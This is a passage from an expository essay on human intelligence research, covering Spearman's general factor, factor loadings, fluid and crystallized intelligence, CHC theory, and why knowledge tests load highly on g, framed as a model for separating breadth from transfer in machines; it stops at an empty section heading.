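# Fluid and crystallized intelligence as a model for separating breadth from transfer in machines

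## What separates breadth from transfer, and how do tests reveal a general ability?

Psychologists have long distinguished crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and the ability to use it, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve problems that earlier learning does not answer. Some AI researchers have borrowed the distinction because a machine can be "general" in the sense that it does well on many tasks or in the sense that it can cope with tasks it has never encountered. Whether the human theory is useful for machines depends a good deal on the human evidence, most of which is statistical.

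Suppose two people, Ruth and Karl, take a fixed test of fifty tasks, and each gets forty-five right. Ruth had practised every task beforehand, while Karl had seen none of them and worked out each answer during the test. If both are then given a fifty-first task of a kind neither has seen, Karl will probably do about as well as before. Ruth's score doesn't let us predict how she will do, because she may reason as well as Karl or may have relied entirely on practice.

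Breadth is how well a test-taker, human or machine, does across a fixed and known set of tasks. Transfer is how well it does in domains that its training or experience did not cover. Ruth and Karl have the same breadth, and Ruth's is as real as Karl's, so anyone who needs those fifty tasks done could hire either of them. They may still differ enormously in transfer.

Karl and Ruth have the same score, so the score cannot show that the puzzles tested transfer for Karl and recall for Ruth. A longer test would not help if Ruth could study all of its puzzles too. To tell which of the two a puzzle measures, we also need to know what the person has practised.

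Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for more than a century. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) recounts that Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence test with Théodore Simon, looked for intelligence in both reasoning and the acquisition of knowledge. Test items therefore came to draw on either. The English psychologist Charles Spearman tried to separate learning from capacity in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He had examination results from a preparatory school, which showed what each boy could currently do in Latin or mathematics. To estimate what he called Native Capacity, he compared each boy's rank in the examinations with his rank by age. A boy who came 20th in the examinations and 22nd by age was placed above a boy who came 15th in the examinations and 16th by age. This method is crude because it removes the advantage of being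 older but leaves in every other difference between the boys' upbringings. The same paper contains the statistical idea on which nearly all later work rests.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far people's standing on one measure goes along with their standing on another. Take each person's distance from the average on the two measures, x and y, and compute

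r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products xy are positive, and so is r. A positive r indicates only a tendency. Musical ability correlated with every school subject in Spearman's data, but he remarked that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

Spearman correlated the boys' results in four subjects with their musical ability and with a test of pitch, in which they heard pairs of tones and wrote down which was higher. For the pitch and music figures, he included only the boys who took music lessons.

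| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used adult intelligence test, counts it among the most replicated findings in the field. Within a single test, at least, some of the pattern is by design, because test-makers keep only the items that correlate positively with the rest, as Anderson explains. But nobody designed Classics to correlate with the ability to tell two tones apart, and that correlation is 0.66.

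Spearman's explanation was that all these activities draw, in different amounts, on one common function. In modern terms he proposed a factor, an unobserved variable that accounts for the correlations among the observed ones. Each person's score on a test is then a sum of two parts:

score on test 1 = λ₁ × factor + a part specific to test 1

The weight λ₁ (lambda) is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test is related to the factor. With a single factor and standardized scores, the loading is the correlation between the two. A factor that accounts for what all the tests in a battery share is the general factor, or g.

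### Three tests, worked through

If the specific parts of two tests are uncorrelated, the tests can correlate only through the factor they share, and their correlation is the product of their loadings: r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂. Loadings can't be observed directly, but this relationship lets us infer them from the correlations between tests.

Say test 1 correlates 0.56 with test 2 and 0.48 with test 3, and tests 2 and 3 correlate 0.42. Multiply the two correlations that involve test 1 and divide by the one that does not. The loadings of tests 2 and 3 cancel, which leaves λ₁ squared. This is Spearman's formula:

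λ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃) = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

The same method gives λ₂ = √(0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48) = 0.7 and λ₃ = √(0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56) = 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in a test's scores that is associated with the factor, which is 64% for test 1, 49% for test 2 and 36% for test 3. The numbers come from the textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, which starts with the loadings, multiplies them to produce a table of correlations, and then recovers the loadings from that table.

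Researchers can choose the sign of a factor because changing all three loadings from positive to negative leaves the correlations the same. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, Brunner (2015) tells his students that they can decide whether the factor is "math ability or math inability".

It is easy to be too impressed by this. Three correlations went in and three loadings came out, so the data had almost no chance to contradict the model. (They had some. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 would give test 1 a loading of 1.46, which is impossible.) A fourth test changes matters, because it adds one unknown loading and three new correlations. Give it a loading of 0.5 and it should correlate 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. Then, however one splits the four tests into two pairs, the product of the two correlations should come out the same:

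0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

If a single general factor explains the correlations among four tests, the three products of paired correlations should be equal. For Spearman's four school subjects, they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close for so few boys. But in later, large batteries of tests, the products differed by more than sampling error could explain, according to Shalizi (2016) in *Factor Models*, a statistics textbook chapter.

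Similar tests share something beyond what they have in common with other tests, as Spearman had already found. Two Latin papers correlated 0.66 with each other, two French papers correlated 0.71, and the Latin papers correlated 0.59 on average with the French ones. If each pair shared only what all four papers had in common, 0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) would be 1, but it is 0.86.

Psychologists now usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with single tests, or subtests, at the bottom. Groups of similar subtests load on broad abilities, such as fluid and crystallized intelligence, and these broad abilities, which correlate with one another, load on g. A subtest's relation to g is its loading on the broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave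 nine tasks to 101 young adults. Their best measure of memory for events loaded 0.84 on a broad factor for that kind of memory, which loaded 0.54 on g, so the task's own relation to g was about 0.45.

### What a factor leaves open

According to Shalizi, Spearman committed a fallacy when he concluded that a general factor must exist because the rule for four tests roughly held in his data. Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose there is no general ability, only a pool of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities the test uses. If three tests draw 640, 490 and 360 of these abilities at random, tests 1 and 2 will share about 314, and their correlation will be 314 / √(640 × 490), or 0.56. The other two correlations will be 0.48 and 0.42. These match the correlations in the worked example, so the formula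 gives the same loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but here a high loading means only that a test uses a large part of the pool. Thomson simulated his model with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes one modern version of this idea, process overlap theory, which holds that test items each call on several mental processes and that no single process is common to all items. Such accounts show that a table of correlations cannot settle whether a general ability exists. Anderson, who accepts g as real, still holds that psychometric theories only describe the test data, and that a theory of intelligence has to identify the mental mechanisms from other evidence.

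Researchers compute factors from differences between people, so a factor need not describe how any one person thinks. If everyone in a sample had exactly the same memory span, they would all still use memory to complete the tests, but it would add nothing to the correlations between scores, and factor analysis of that sample could not detect it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), accept that a factor may cause differences between people's scores, but argue that in models of this kind the causal relation does not hold within an individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) reports Weinberger's objection that a factor which causes anything must do so within a person. If so, anyone who calls g a cause must explain what it does inside someone's head, which correlations between people do not show.

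Schmiedek and colleagues studied variation within people by having 101 volunteers repeat the nine tasks on about a hundred days each. This let them test whether a person who does unusually well on one task on a given day also does unusually well on the others. They measured how evenly the tasks shared in the leading dimension of variation, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The figure was 2.93 for differences between people and, with the effects of practice removed, 1.06 for variation within people. They also used the correlations found between people to predict each person's daily ups and downs, but for almost all the tasks this worked no better than guessing that person's own average.

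That is strong evidence that the structure of differences between people does not carry over to changes within one person. It is weaker evidence against a general mechanism, because a mechanism can matter every day without varying from day to day. A car's engine size, for example, never changes but still greatly affects how fast the car goes.

The result is similar for development, which takes longer than daily fluctuation. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four longitudinal studies of children in Greek-speaking schools. g was strong at each point in time but very weakly related to how individual children developed. Two of the studies had only two real rounds of testing, to which the researchers added modelled rounds, so the study with three real annual rounds probably deserves more weight. In that study, the organization of abilities stayed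 highly stable, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second.

Factors also depend on who is in the sample. Spearman knew that correlations among academic subjects at Columbia University were smaller than his and fitted his scheme poorly. He attributed this to students choosing their subjects and dividing their effort as they liked, which disrupts any natural connection between subjects. In a group of thirty-six village children, he found a correlation of −0.25 between brightness and telling tones apart. Age was affecting the two measures in opposite directions, and correcting for age and measurement error changed the correlation to +0.41. He put little trust in either number because the group was so small, but he concluded that an overlooked factor could reverse a result and that testing more children of the same kind would not fix the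 problem.

The difference between samples that matters for Ruth is how much people have practised. Binet reported that tests correlate with intelligence on a first attempt and hardly at all on a second. Spearman found the opposite, with higher correlations among people who had practised. The data from Schmiedek and colleagues are much better than either man's. Before the hundred sessions, their working-memory tasks, which require people to hold and update information in mind, correlated between 0.82 and 0.96 with a separate test of reasoning. Afterwards they correlated between 0.50 and 0.68, and the fall was statistically significant at two of the three speeds of presentation. The memory-for-events tasks showed no significant change. So practice can spoil a test, though it does not always, and a loading estimated from people like Karl may not hold for people who have drilled the tasks as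 Ruth did.

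## What are fluid and crystallized intelligence, and are they two abilities?

Spearman's g is a single dimension, and he treated the effects of schooling and practice as something to correct for. Raymond Cattell, a psychologist trying to build a culture-free intelligence test, gave them a place in the theory instead. In 1943 he proposed that adults have two kinds of mental capacity (his definitions are reprinted in Brown 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*). Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. Crystallized ability consists of habits of discrimination that a person built up long ago in a particular field, using fluid ability, and can now use without fresh insight. Cattell thought that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. He therefore expected intelligence tests to measure mostly fluid ability in children, and adults' best performances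 to depend on crystallized ability.

A figure matrix is the standard fluid item. The test-taker has to work out what belongs in the empty cell:

| First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|
| ○ △ | △ □ | ○ □ |
| □ ☆ | ☆ ○ | □ ○ |
| △ ☆ | ○ △ | ? |

In each row, the third cell contains the shapes that appear in exactly one of the first two cells, so the answer is a star and a circle. Finding this takes no particular knowledge, but the test-taker has to notice the rule and keep it in mind while checking it. In a typical crystallized item, the test-taker has to choose which word means the same as *garrulous* from greedy, talkative, rocky and cheerful. Someone who has never seen the word can only guess, however well they reason.

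Many test items can be solved with either fluid or crystallized intelligence. John Horn, a student of Cattell's, gave a puzzle about a hospital with 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others are barefoot, and the rest wear two shoes. How many shoes are there? Someone who has learned algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients and add x + 2 × (100 − x)/2, which comes to 100 whatever x is. A child who has never seen algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, and so get the same answer and the same mark. Johnson and Gottesman (2006), in *Clarifying process versus structure in human intelligence*, treat this as a general problem for testing, because people can solve most problems by several strategies, which makes it hard to be sure that a task measures a particular ability.

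### Hebb's patients and investment theory

The distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence comes at least as much from studies of brain surgery patients as from factor analysis. In the late 1930s the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal whose surgeons had removed brain tissue to stop epileptic seizures. One of them, a 27-year-old known as K.M., lost both frontal lobes. His IQ on the Stanford-Binet scale, a standard test of the day, rose from 83 before the operation to 94 afterwards. He had taken the tests several times, so practice may explain some of the gain, but his scores showed no sign of a collapse. Hebb and the surgeon, Wilder Penfield, suspected that the available tests did not detect the damage. They expected it to show in how patients planned their affairs or adapted to drastic changes.

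Hebb's explanation was that intellectual development includes both direct intellectual power, which comes from the maturing of the nervous system, and the lasting changes this power produces in how a person sees and approaches problems. An adult can therefore keep using a store of solutions after losing some of the power that created it.

Hebb presented this hypothesis at a September 1941 conference that Cattell attended. Later that month Cattell sent him two pages on "fluid" and "crystallized" ability, and Hebb replied that they repeated his own hypothesis in other words. After some tense letters, Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of the theory. Cattell's main addition was to identify fluid ability with Spearman's g, at least in children. Brown concludes from the correspondence that the ideas were Hebb's and that Cattell renamed them, though Cattell later said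 he had reached the same position independently, through factor analysis.

Cattell compared crystallized ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living process once reached. This idea became investment theory. According to a summary quoted in *Intelligence a psychometric overview*, each person first develops a single ability to perceive relations, called fluid ability, which depends on the development of the whole cortex. People gain crystallized ability by investing fluid ability in particular learning experiences. How much they gain also depends on how much time they put in and how much the subject interests them.

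Investment theory predicts more than a bare list of two abilities would:

- Among people with similar schooling and culture, those with more fluid ability should end up with more crystallized ability, so the two should correlate.
- People who have equal fluid ability but come from different cultures should differ in crystallized ability. Johnson and Gottesman point out that this is the theoretical basis for arguing that many intelligence tests are culturally biased.
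- Brain damage early in life should stunt both abilities, because a child needs the fluid kind to build the crystallized kind. Damage in adulthood should spare much of what the person has already built.
- If researchers follow the same people for years, a high fluid score at one age should predict faster growth in knowledge afterwards.

Hebb had already reported the pattern of early and late injuries. Injuries around birth reduced both verbal and non-verbal abilities, whereas many adult patients kept a good vocabulary and did badly on other tests. But those cases helped to inspire the theory, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it. Direct support from other sources is still limited, according to Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*

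### Cattell's "critical experiment"

Cattell had no adequate factor study of his proposal until 1963, when he published what he called a critical experiment. He tested 277 boys and girls in the seventh and eighth grades. The documentation for a public copy of the data, *cattell* (Revelle, 2021), lists twelve ability tests. Eight came from the work of Louis Thurstone, who had argued for several "primary mental abilities." These eight covered verbal, spatial, reasoning and numerical ability, with two tests for each. The other four were "culture fair" tests of series, classification, matrices and topology. Cattell also included measures of personality.

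With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of two products of loadings, one for each factor. Suppose a matrix test loads 0.8 on a fluid factor and 0.2 on a crystallized one, and a vocabulary test loads 0.2 and 0.8. Their correlation is then

r = (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32

Someone who believes in g can describe the same tests differently. Let both load √0.50, or about 0.71, on a general factor. Let a second factor contrast the two kinds of test, so that matrices load √0.18, or about 0.42, and vocabulary loads −0.42. The correlation is

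r = 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32

The first description has two abilities and the second has one general ability plus a difference in profile, yet they fit equally well. Adding more tests does not help choose between them, because researchers can always turn the axes, which psychologists call rotation, without changing any correlation. Thurstone preferred the rotation with "simple structure", where each test loads strongly on a few factors and close to zero on the others. This works best when the study includes many measures that should be unrelated to the factors, because they show where zero is. Cattell's personality measures served that purpose.

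He then looked for factors among the group factors and found two general ones. This was stronger evidence than that of 1943. However, simple structure is a preference about how to describe correlations, and the same correlations can be described in other ways. The participants were also young children, whereas the theory's most distinctive claims concern adults. And the culture-fair tests were non-verbal, so a factor common to them might reflect the ability to work with figures more than the ability to solve novel problems.

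Horn and Cattell extended the work in 1966 with a larger set of abilities. Schneider (2025), in *Horn & Cattell (1966)*, reanalysed their data on 297 people with modern methods, leaving out the personality measures because they cluttered the results. The two-factor solution resembled Cattell's original pair. Adding a third factor separated out general speed. A fourth split the fluid factor into reasoning and visual processing, and a fifth split speed into simple processing speed and speed of retrieval from memory. A standard check, which compares the factors with those random data would produce, suggested keeping four or perhaps five.

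The data contain the fluid–crystallized split, along with other divisions among abilities. These results have also narrowed the meaning of "fluid". Cattell's early fluid ability included much of what psychologists now count as visual processing, whereas modern fluid ability (Gf) is closer to reasoning alone.

### From two abilities to a hierarchy

In 1993 the psychologist John B. Carroll published the largest survey of this kind, a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets. He used exploratory factor analysis, which groups tests by how their scores correlate instead of checking how well the data fit groups chosen beforehand. Carroll arrived at a hierarchy of narrow abilities, broad abilities and g. Gf and Gc were prominent among the broad abilities, which also included memory, visual and auditory processing, and speed.

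Horn had meanwhile expanded the original pair into nine or ten broad abilities, which closely resembled Carroll's. The two men had met in 1985, when Horn presented his model during planning for the revision of a widely used test battery. In the late 1990s Kevin McGrew combined the two schemes into what psychologists now call Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. A later version has ten well-established broad abilities and six tentative ones.

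The merger left one disagreement unresolved. Carroll thought the evidence for g was overwhelming, and Horn never accepted it. Their dispute is hard to settle with correlations because different loadings on g can produce the same correlation. If Gf and Gc correlate 0.56, their loadings could be 0.8 and 0.7. Gf could also have a loading of 1 and Gc a loading of 0.56, in which case Gf is g. With three broad abilities, as with three tests, a model with g will nearly always fit, so Carroll's version and Horn's, which has correlated abilities and no g, do equally well. A fourth broad ability makes g testable, but even a good fit would not answer Thomson's objection.

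Horn had other reasons. One was that g would turn out differently depending on which tests went into the battery. This was a good argument because it was testable, and it seems to have failed: Johnson and Gottesman report that the general factors of three widely known batteries did not differ as it predicted. (Thomson's account could accommodate that result too, since large and varied batteries would sample much the same pool.)

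Horn's other reason was developmental. *Intelligence* (Linn, 1989), the introduction to a volume of symposium papers, summarizes his case for several distinct intelligences that develop in different ways and therefore need separate study. In the same volume, Sandra Scarr defended general intelligence, arguing that a concept combining many abilities has considerable practical use. The two positions are compatible, because a total score can be very useful for predicting school performance even if it adds together abilities that grow and decline for different reasons.

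In *On the interpretation of the CHC factor Gc*, Kan and colleagues (2011) point out that psychologists treat Gc in CHC theory both as a distinct mental capacity and as the crystallized intelligence of investment theory. They argue that it cannot be both, because if knowledge comes from using fluid ability, then Gc is a statistical summary of what a person has learned and Gf is the only capacity involved. They fitted the CHC model to an existing data set and found that Gf was statistically indistinguishable from g, while Gc was equivalent to verbal comprehension. Removing Gc and g did not worsen the fit. This is weak evidence because it comes from one data set, and the outcome depends on which knowledge tests that data set includes. Even without this result, accepting investment theory in full means believing in one ability and the knowledge it produces.

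### Ageing, generations and brain damage

Gf and Gc change differently with age, which we would not expect if they were one ability under two names. Vocabulary and general knowledge typically rise slowly, stay fairly stable through most of adulthood and start to fall after about 65. Performance on novel reasoning problems peaks much earlier, between 20 and 27 by common estimates, and then declines. In a commentary printed beside Johnson and Gottesman's, James and Alan Kaufman describe the growth curves as dramatically different across numerous adult tests. They think this is better evidence that Gf and g are distinct than any factor analysis is that they are the same.

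The size of the fluid decline is less certain than its direction. A researcher who tests people of different ages in the same year compares generations as well as ages, and average scores have risen from one generation to the next (the Flynn effect). If scores on a test rise by 3 points a decade, a 70-year-old will score 15 points below a 20-year-old on average, even if nobody's ability has declined. Testing the same people repeatedly avoids this problem, but practice raises their later scores. The true decline probably lies between the estimates from these two methods.

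Scores have risen more across generations on fluid tests than on crystallized ones, so here too the two kinds of score have moved separately. This supports Cattell's distinction, but it fits poorly with the idea that culture affects fluid tests least. A likely explanation is that later generations are more used to looking for the kinds of rules that matrix problems depend on, such as the one about shapes that appear only once in a row. If so, much of the rise reflects a learned habit.

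Cattell had allowed for something like this in an early paper with colleagues, which treated a person's performance on an intelligence test as a sum of influences and gave familiarity with tests its own term, separate from general ability. The same research compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, and Cattell's own culture-free test ranked only second in freedom from culture. Horn likewise described fluid intelligence as reflecting incidental learning as well as the state of the nervous system. According to Linn, Lloyd Humphreys went further and defined intelligence itself as a person's acquired repertoire of intellectual skills. It is therefore safer to say that fluid tests reduce dependence on specific prior learning than to say that they eliminate it.

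Patients with brain damage allow a cleaner comparison than generations do, because the same person takes both kinds of test. Eight years after an operation on his right temporal lobe, Hebb's patient R.M. scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests. He scored below average on several non-language tests and failed another completely. Hebb noted that R.M.'s conversation and Stanford–Binet score would together have been convincing evidence of an unimpaired intellect. Other patients showed the reverse, with verbal abilities well below non-verbal ones. But these cases separate words from figures at least as clearly as they separate old learning from new problems.

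A 1995 study by John Duncan and colleagues comes closer to what Cattell needed. Their patients had frontal lobe damage but still scored high on the Wechsler scale, an adult intelligence test with verbal and performance sections. They did badly on Cattell's Culture Fair test. General weakness on tests can't explain this difference, and trouble with visual material should have lowered their Wechsler performance scores too.

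Choosing patients for their high scores on one test can make their lower scores on another look like a deficit. If two tests correlate 0.7, healthy people who score 130 on one will average only about 121 on the other. It therefore matters that Duncan and colleagues also compared their patients with healthy people. In these patients, damage to one region lowered fluid performance far more than the Wechsler score. This fits what Hebb and Penfield suspected about K.M., but it fits less well with Cattell's belief that fluid ability depends on the cortex as a whole.

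### Evidence against a clean division

The curves for ageing show averages, which can diverge even when individual changes are linked. If one woman loses 2 points on a fluid test and gains 5 in vocabulary over ten years, while another loses 10 and gains 1, the average fluid score falls by 6 and the average vocabulary score rises by 3. The two curves move in opposite directions, yet the woman who lost less on the fluid test also gained more in vocabulary.

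Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues found this kind of link in 2022, when they showed that people whose fluid abilities decline faster also tend to do worse over time on crystallized ones. This counts against the idea that people make up for lost reasoning with extra knowledge, since those who lose the most reasoning tend to have the least knowledge to compensate with. It also suggests that some causes of cognitive aging affect both abilities. That doesn't make them one ability, just as eyesight and hearing are separate senses even though poor health can damage both. But Gf and Gc are much less independent in old age than their average curves imply. Schmiedek and colleagues, by contrast, found that daily fluctuations were hardly shared across tasks, so the result depends a great deal on the period over which people are observed.

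Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard challenged the division more directly in 2005. Psychologists often treat fluid tests as tests with figures and crystallized tests as tests with words, because the usual examples differ in both respects. The two distinctions come apart once one fills in the other combinations:

| | Depends little on prior learning | Depends heavily on prior learning |
|---|---|---|
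| Words | Seeing how familiar words are related | Defining *garrulous* |
| Figures | Completing a matrix | Naming a bird from its outline |

If the fluid–crystallized model is right, people's scores should group by column. If an older model by the British psychologist Philip Vernon is right, they should group by row, into verbal and perceptual abilities. Johnson and Bouchard fitted both models to the same data with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the groups beforehand and measures how well they reproduce the correlations between scores. Vernon's model fitted better, and adding a factor for mentally rotating images improved its fit further. The resulting model has three broad abilities, verbal, perceptual and rotational, with g above them.

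The model also fitted best in two other comparisons. But all three comparisons came from overlapping teams that included Johnson, and they tested earlier versions of the rival models, so an advocate of CHC theory could reasonably ask for a test against the current version. Even so, most psychologists had taken the fluid–crystallized structure for granted without comparing it with an alternative, and it fitted less well when researchers made the comparison. The result also casts doubt on Cattell's 1963 experiment, because its fluid tests were non-verbal.

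Johnson and Gottesman conclude that psychologists should stop using fluid and crystallized intelligence to describe how people differ, but that the theory may still help explain how intellectual performance develops within an individual. A factor model can group the matrix with the bird's outline because the same people are good at both, even if they use different processes for each. People recognize the bird from memory but have to work out the matrix on the spot, and brain damage or age can affect one of these processes more than the other.

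The evidence is considerably better for two ways of reaching an answer than for two separate abilities that divide all mental tests between them. The first way relies mainly on what a person already knows, and the second on working it out. Most real tests draw on some of each.

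## Which tests say most about general ability, knowledge tests or novel problems?

Psychologists disagree about whether tests that draw mainly on knowledge or those that draw mainly on reasoning reveal more about general ability, or g. Among broad abilities, fluid intelligence is usually closest to g, often so close that researchers cannot tell the two apart. Among single subtests, however, vocabulary and general knowledge, which belong to crystallized intelligence, often have the highest loadings on g. Sarraf and colleagues call this the g paradox.

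The psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson argued in 1984 that fluid intelligence (Gf) and the general factor (g) are the same. *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor* (Kvist and Gustafsson, 2007) explains that Spearman's account of g, as the ability to grasp relations and apply them, closely matched Horn and Cattell's account of Gf, and that Gustafsson found a perfect relationship between the two in a series of studies. Some other researchers have found the same, but not all. Carroll did not find a perfect relationship when he reanalysed the 1984 data with exploratory methods, though he came close in 2003 with confirmatory methods.

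In 2020, Jacqueline Caemmerer and colleagues analysed a much larger dataset, with 66 subtests from six test batteries and 3,927 people aged 6 to 18. Gf loaded 0.99 on g, and Gc loaded 0.81. Sarraf and colleagues used the same model to calculate each subtest's loading on g, correcting for random error in the scores. The order reversed for subtests, with an average loading of 0.71 for twelve Gc subtests and 0.66 for twelve Gf subtests.

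Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in two American batteries for children and adolescents:

| Loading on g | Kaufman-II | Woodcock–Johnson III |
|---|---|---|
| Gf | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gc | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Best Gc subtest | 0.72 (Riddles) | 0.67 (General Information) |
| Best Gf subtest | 0.70 (Pattern Reasoning) | 0.66 (Concept Formation) |

The 1.00 is partly a modelling decision. The part of Gf unrelated to g did not differ significantly from zero in any age group, so the researchers set it to zero. The gaps between the best subtests are only 0.02 and 0.01, too small to mean much. But we need to explain why knowledge tests do as well as reasoning tests, since knowledge tests belong to a broad ability that is less closely related to g.

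### How both findings can hold

Both findings can hold because a subtest's relation to g is the product of two loadings. Here are some invented numbers:

matrices: 1.0 × 0.65 = 0.65

vocabulary: 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75

In this example, Gf is identical to g, but a matrix test is a mediocre measure of Gf. Vocabulary measures Gc so well that it is the better measure of g, even though Gc is less closely linked to g. The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Dividing the averages from Caemmerer's data by the loadings of the broad abilities gives a loading of about 0.67 on Gf for a typical fluid subtest and about 0.88 on Gc for a typical crystallized one.

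So which kind of test is better depends on how many tests a psychologist can give. If n tests each load λ on a broad ability and otherwise have nothing in common, their total correlates with that ability at

√(nλ² / (1 + (n − 1)λ²))

Multiplying by the broad ability's loading on g gives the total's correlation with g. With the same invented loadings, the results are:

| Number of tests | All fluid | All crystallized |
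|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

A single vocabulary test measures general ability better than a single reasoning test, but with ten tests of the same kind, reasoning tests do better. The total score on vocabulary tests can't correlate with general ability above 0.85, because adding more of them only improves the measurement of crystallized intelligence (Gc). The total score on reasoning tests keeps becoming a better measure because each new test involves different irrelevant skills, whose effects increasingly cancel out.

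This arithmetic makes the two findings compatible, but it does not explain why a single fluid test is such a weak measure of Gf. Kvist and Gustafsson point to a 1998 study by Bertil Mårdberg and Berit Carlstedt, who split each test in a battery into two halves. If the halves correlate more strongly than their shared broad ability predicts, the excess comes from a stable skill specific to that test, such as skill at matrix puzzles. An ordinary factor model treats that skill as random error. Mårdberg and Carlstedt found much more of this test-specific variation in spatial and reasoning tests than in verbal ones.

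Sarraf and colleagues suggest a practical reason. Reasoning, working memory and control of attention all contribute to Gf, but an item that relied heavily on all of them would be too hard for most people, so each fluid test measures only part of Gf. Knowledge tests don't have this problem, because someone who knows many of the words on one list will probably know many on another.

A test's loading on g also depends on the other tests in the battery. Kvist and Gustafsson cite a 2005 study in which Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee found that crystallized tests had the highest loadings when a battery contained several of them, but not when it contained only one. When a battery contains several verbal tests, the general factor can include some of the variance that only those tests share. In 2006 Ashton and Lee found no difference between verbal and reasoning tests in two large batteries. The advantage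 of knowledge tests is therefore small and does not appear in every battery.

### Kan's study of culture and heritability

In *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* (2013), Kan, Wicherts and colleagues examined whether the subtests that depend most on culture are also the ones most closely related to g. They measured cultural dependence as the average share of a subtest's items that had to change when a Wechsler test was adapted for 13 countries. That share was 35% for Vocabulary, 22% for Information (general knowledge), 15% for Comprehension, 9% for Similarities, 8% for Arithmetic, and no more than 3% for any of the other six subtests.

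They called this share the subtest's cultural load. In the children's Wechsler scale, cultural load correlated 0.82 with the proportion of variance that a subtest shared with general intelligence. In the adult scale, the correlation was 0.83. Both figures account for differences in subtest reliability.

These correlations are very high, but they come from only eleven subtests, none of which is a matrix test. The subtests with the lowest cultural load include copying symbols at speed, repeating strings of digits and assembling objects from pieces. The study is good evidence that vocabulary is a better measure of g than copying symbols, but much weaker evidence that it is a better measure than novel reasoning. Kvist and Gustafsson had earlier made the same criticism of a 2006 analysis by Gilles Gignac, which used mostly Wechsler tests and concluded that crystallized subtests are the best indicators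 of g.

Kan and colleagues' other main result concerns heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing how alike identical and fraternal twins are. Investment theory predicts that knowledge should be less heritable than reasoning, because people also differ in their schooling and other opportunities to learn. Kan and colleagues combined data from 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants and found the opposite in adults: subtests with higher cultural loads tended to be more heritable (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation in children was 0.30 and not statistically significant.

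The only study that followed the same twins from childhood into adulthood is consistent with this difference between the ages. The heritability of verbal IQ rose from 0.46 to 0.84, while that of non-verbal IQ rose from 0.64 to 0.74, which was not a significant increase. Kan and colleagues separately analyzed 42 subtests taken by 126 pairs of adult twins raised apart. Subtests more closely related to g were again more heritable, with a correlation of 0.50.

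The most culture-dependent abilities can be the most heritable because genes can influence what people are exposed to. Suppose a girl's genes make learning to read slightly easier for her. She reads more than other children, teachers give her harder books, and she goes on to a job that involves a lot of reading. By forty she has a huge vocabulary. An identical twin would probably have ended up in similar surroundings, so a twin study would credit much of the effect of all that reading to genes.

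Kan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, though their data could not test it against others. Learning a vocabulary over many years might take more reasoning than any hour-long fluid test. Alternatively, people in a society might have such similar exposure to words that the remaining differences in their vocabulary are mostly genetic. Kan and colleagues doubt this because schools differ so much.

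### A lifetime of learning

If g is mainly reasoning ability, vocabulary tests may load highly on it because people reasoned when they learned the words, even though recalling them takes little effort. Kvist and Gustafsson note that people learn most new words by inferring their meaning from context. A test of forty words therefore samples from thousands of occasions on which a person reasoned, whereas a matrix test samples only the reasoning done during the test.

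On this account, vocabulary is a good indicator of g because fluid ability (Gf) produced it, as investment theory holds. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested the theory's predictions about growth in 2004, and later researchers have cited their study both for and against the theory. Sarraf and colleagues quote its conclusion that fluid ability does not seem to be invested in crystallized abilities. Kaufman and colleagues cite its finding that fluid ability predicted later changes in academic achievement, while achievement did not lead changes in fluid ability. The two findings can both be right, because school achievement and crystallized ability are different outcomes. Together, though, they fit investment theory poorly, since it predicts that fluid ability should drive both outcomes.

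### Abilities that build one another

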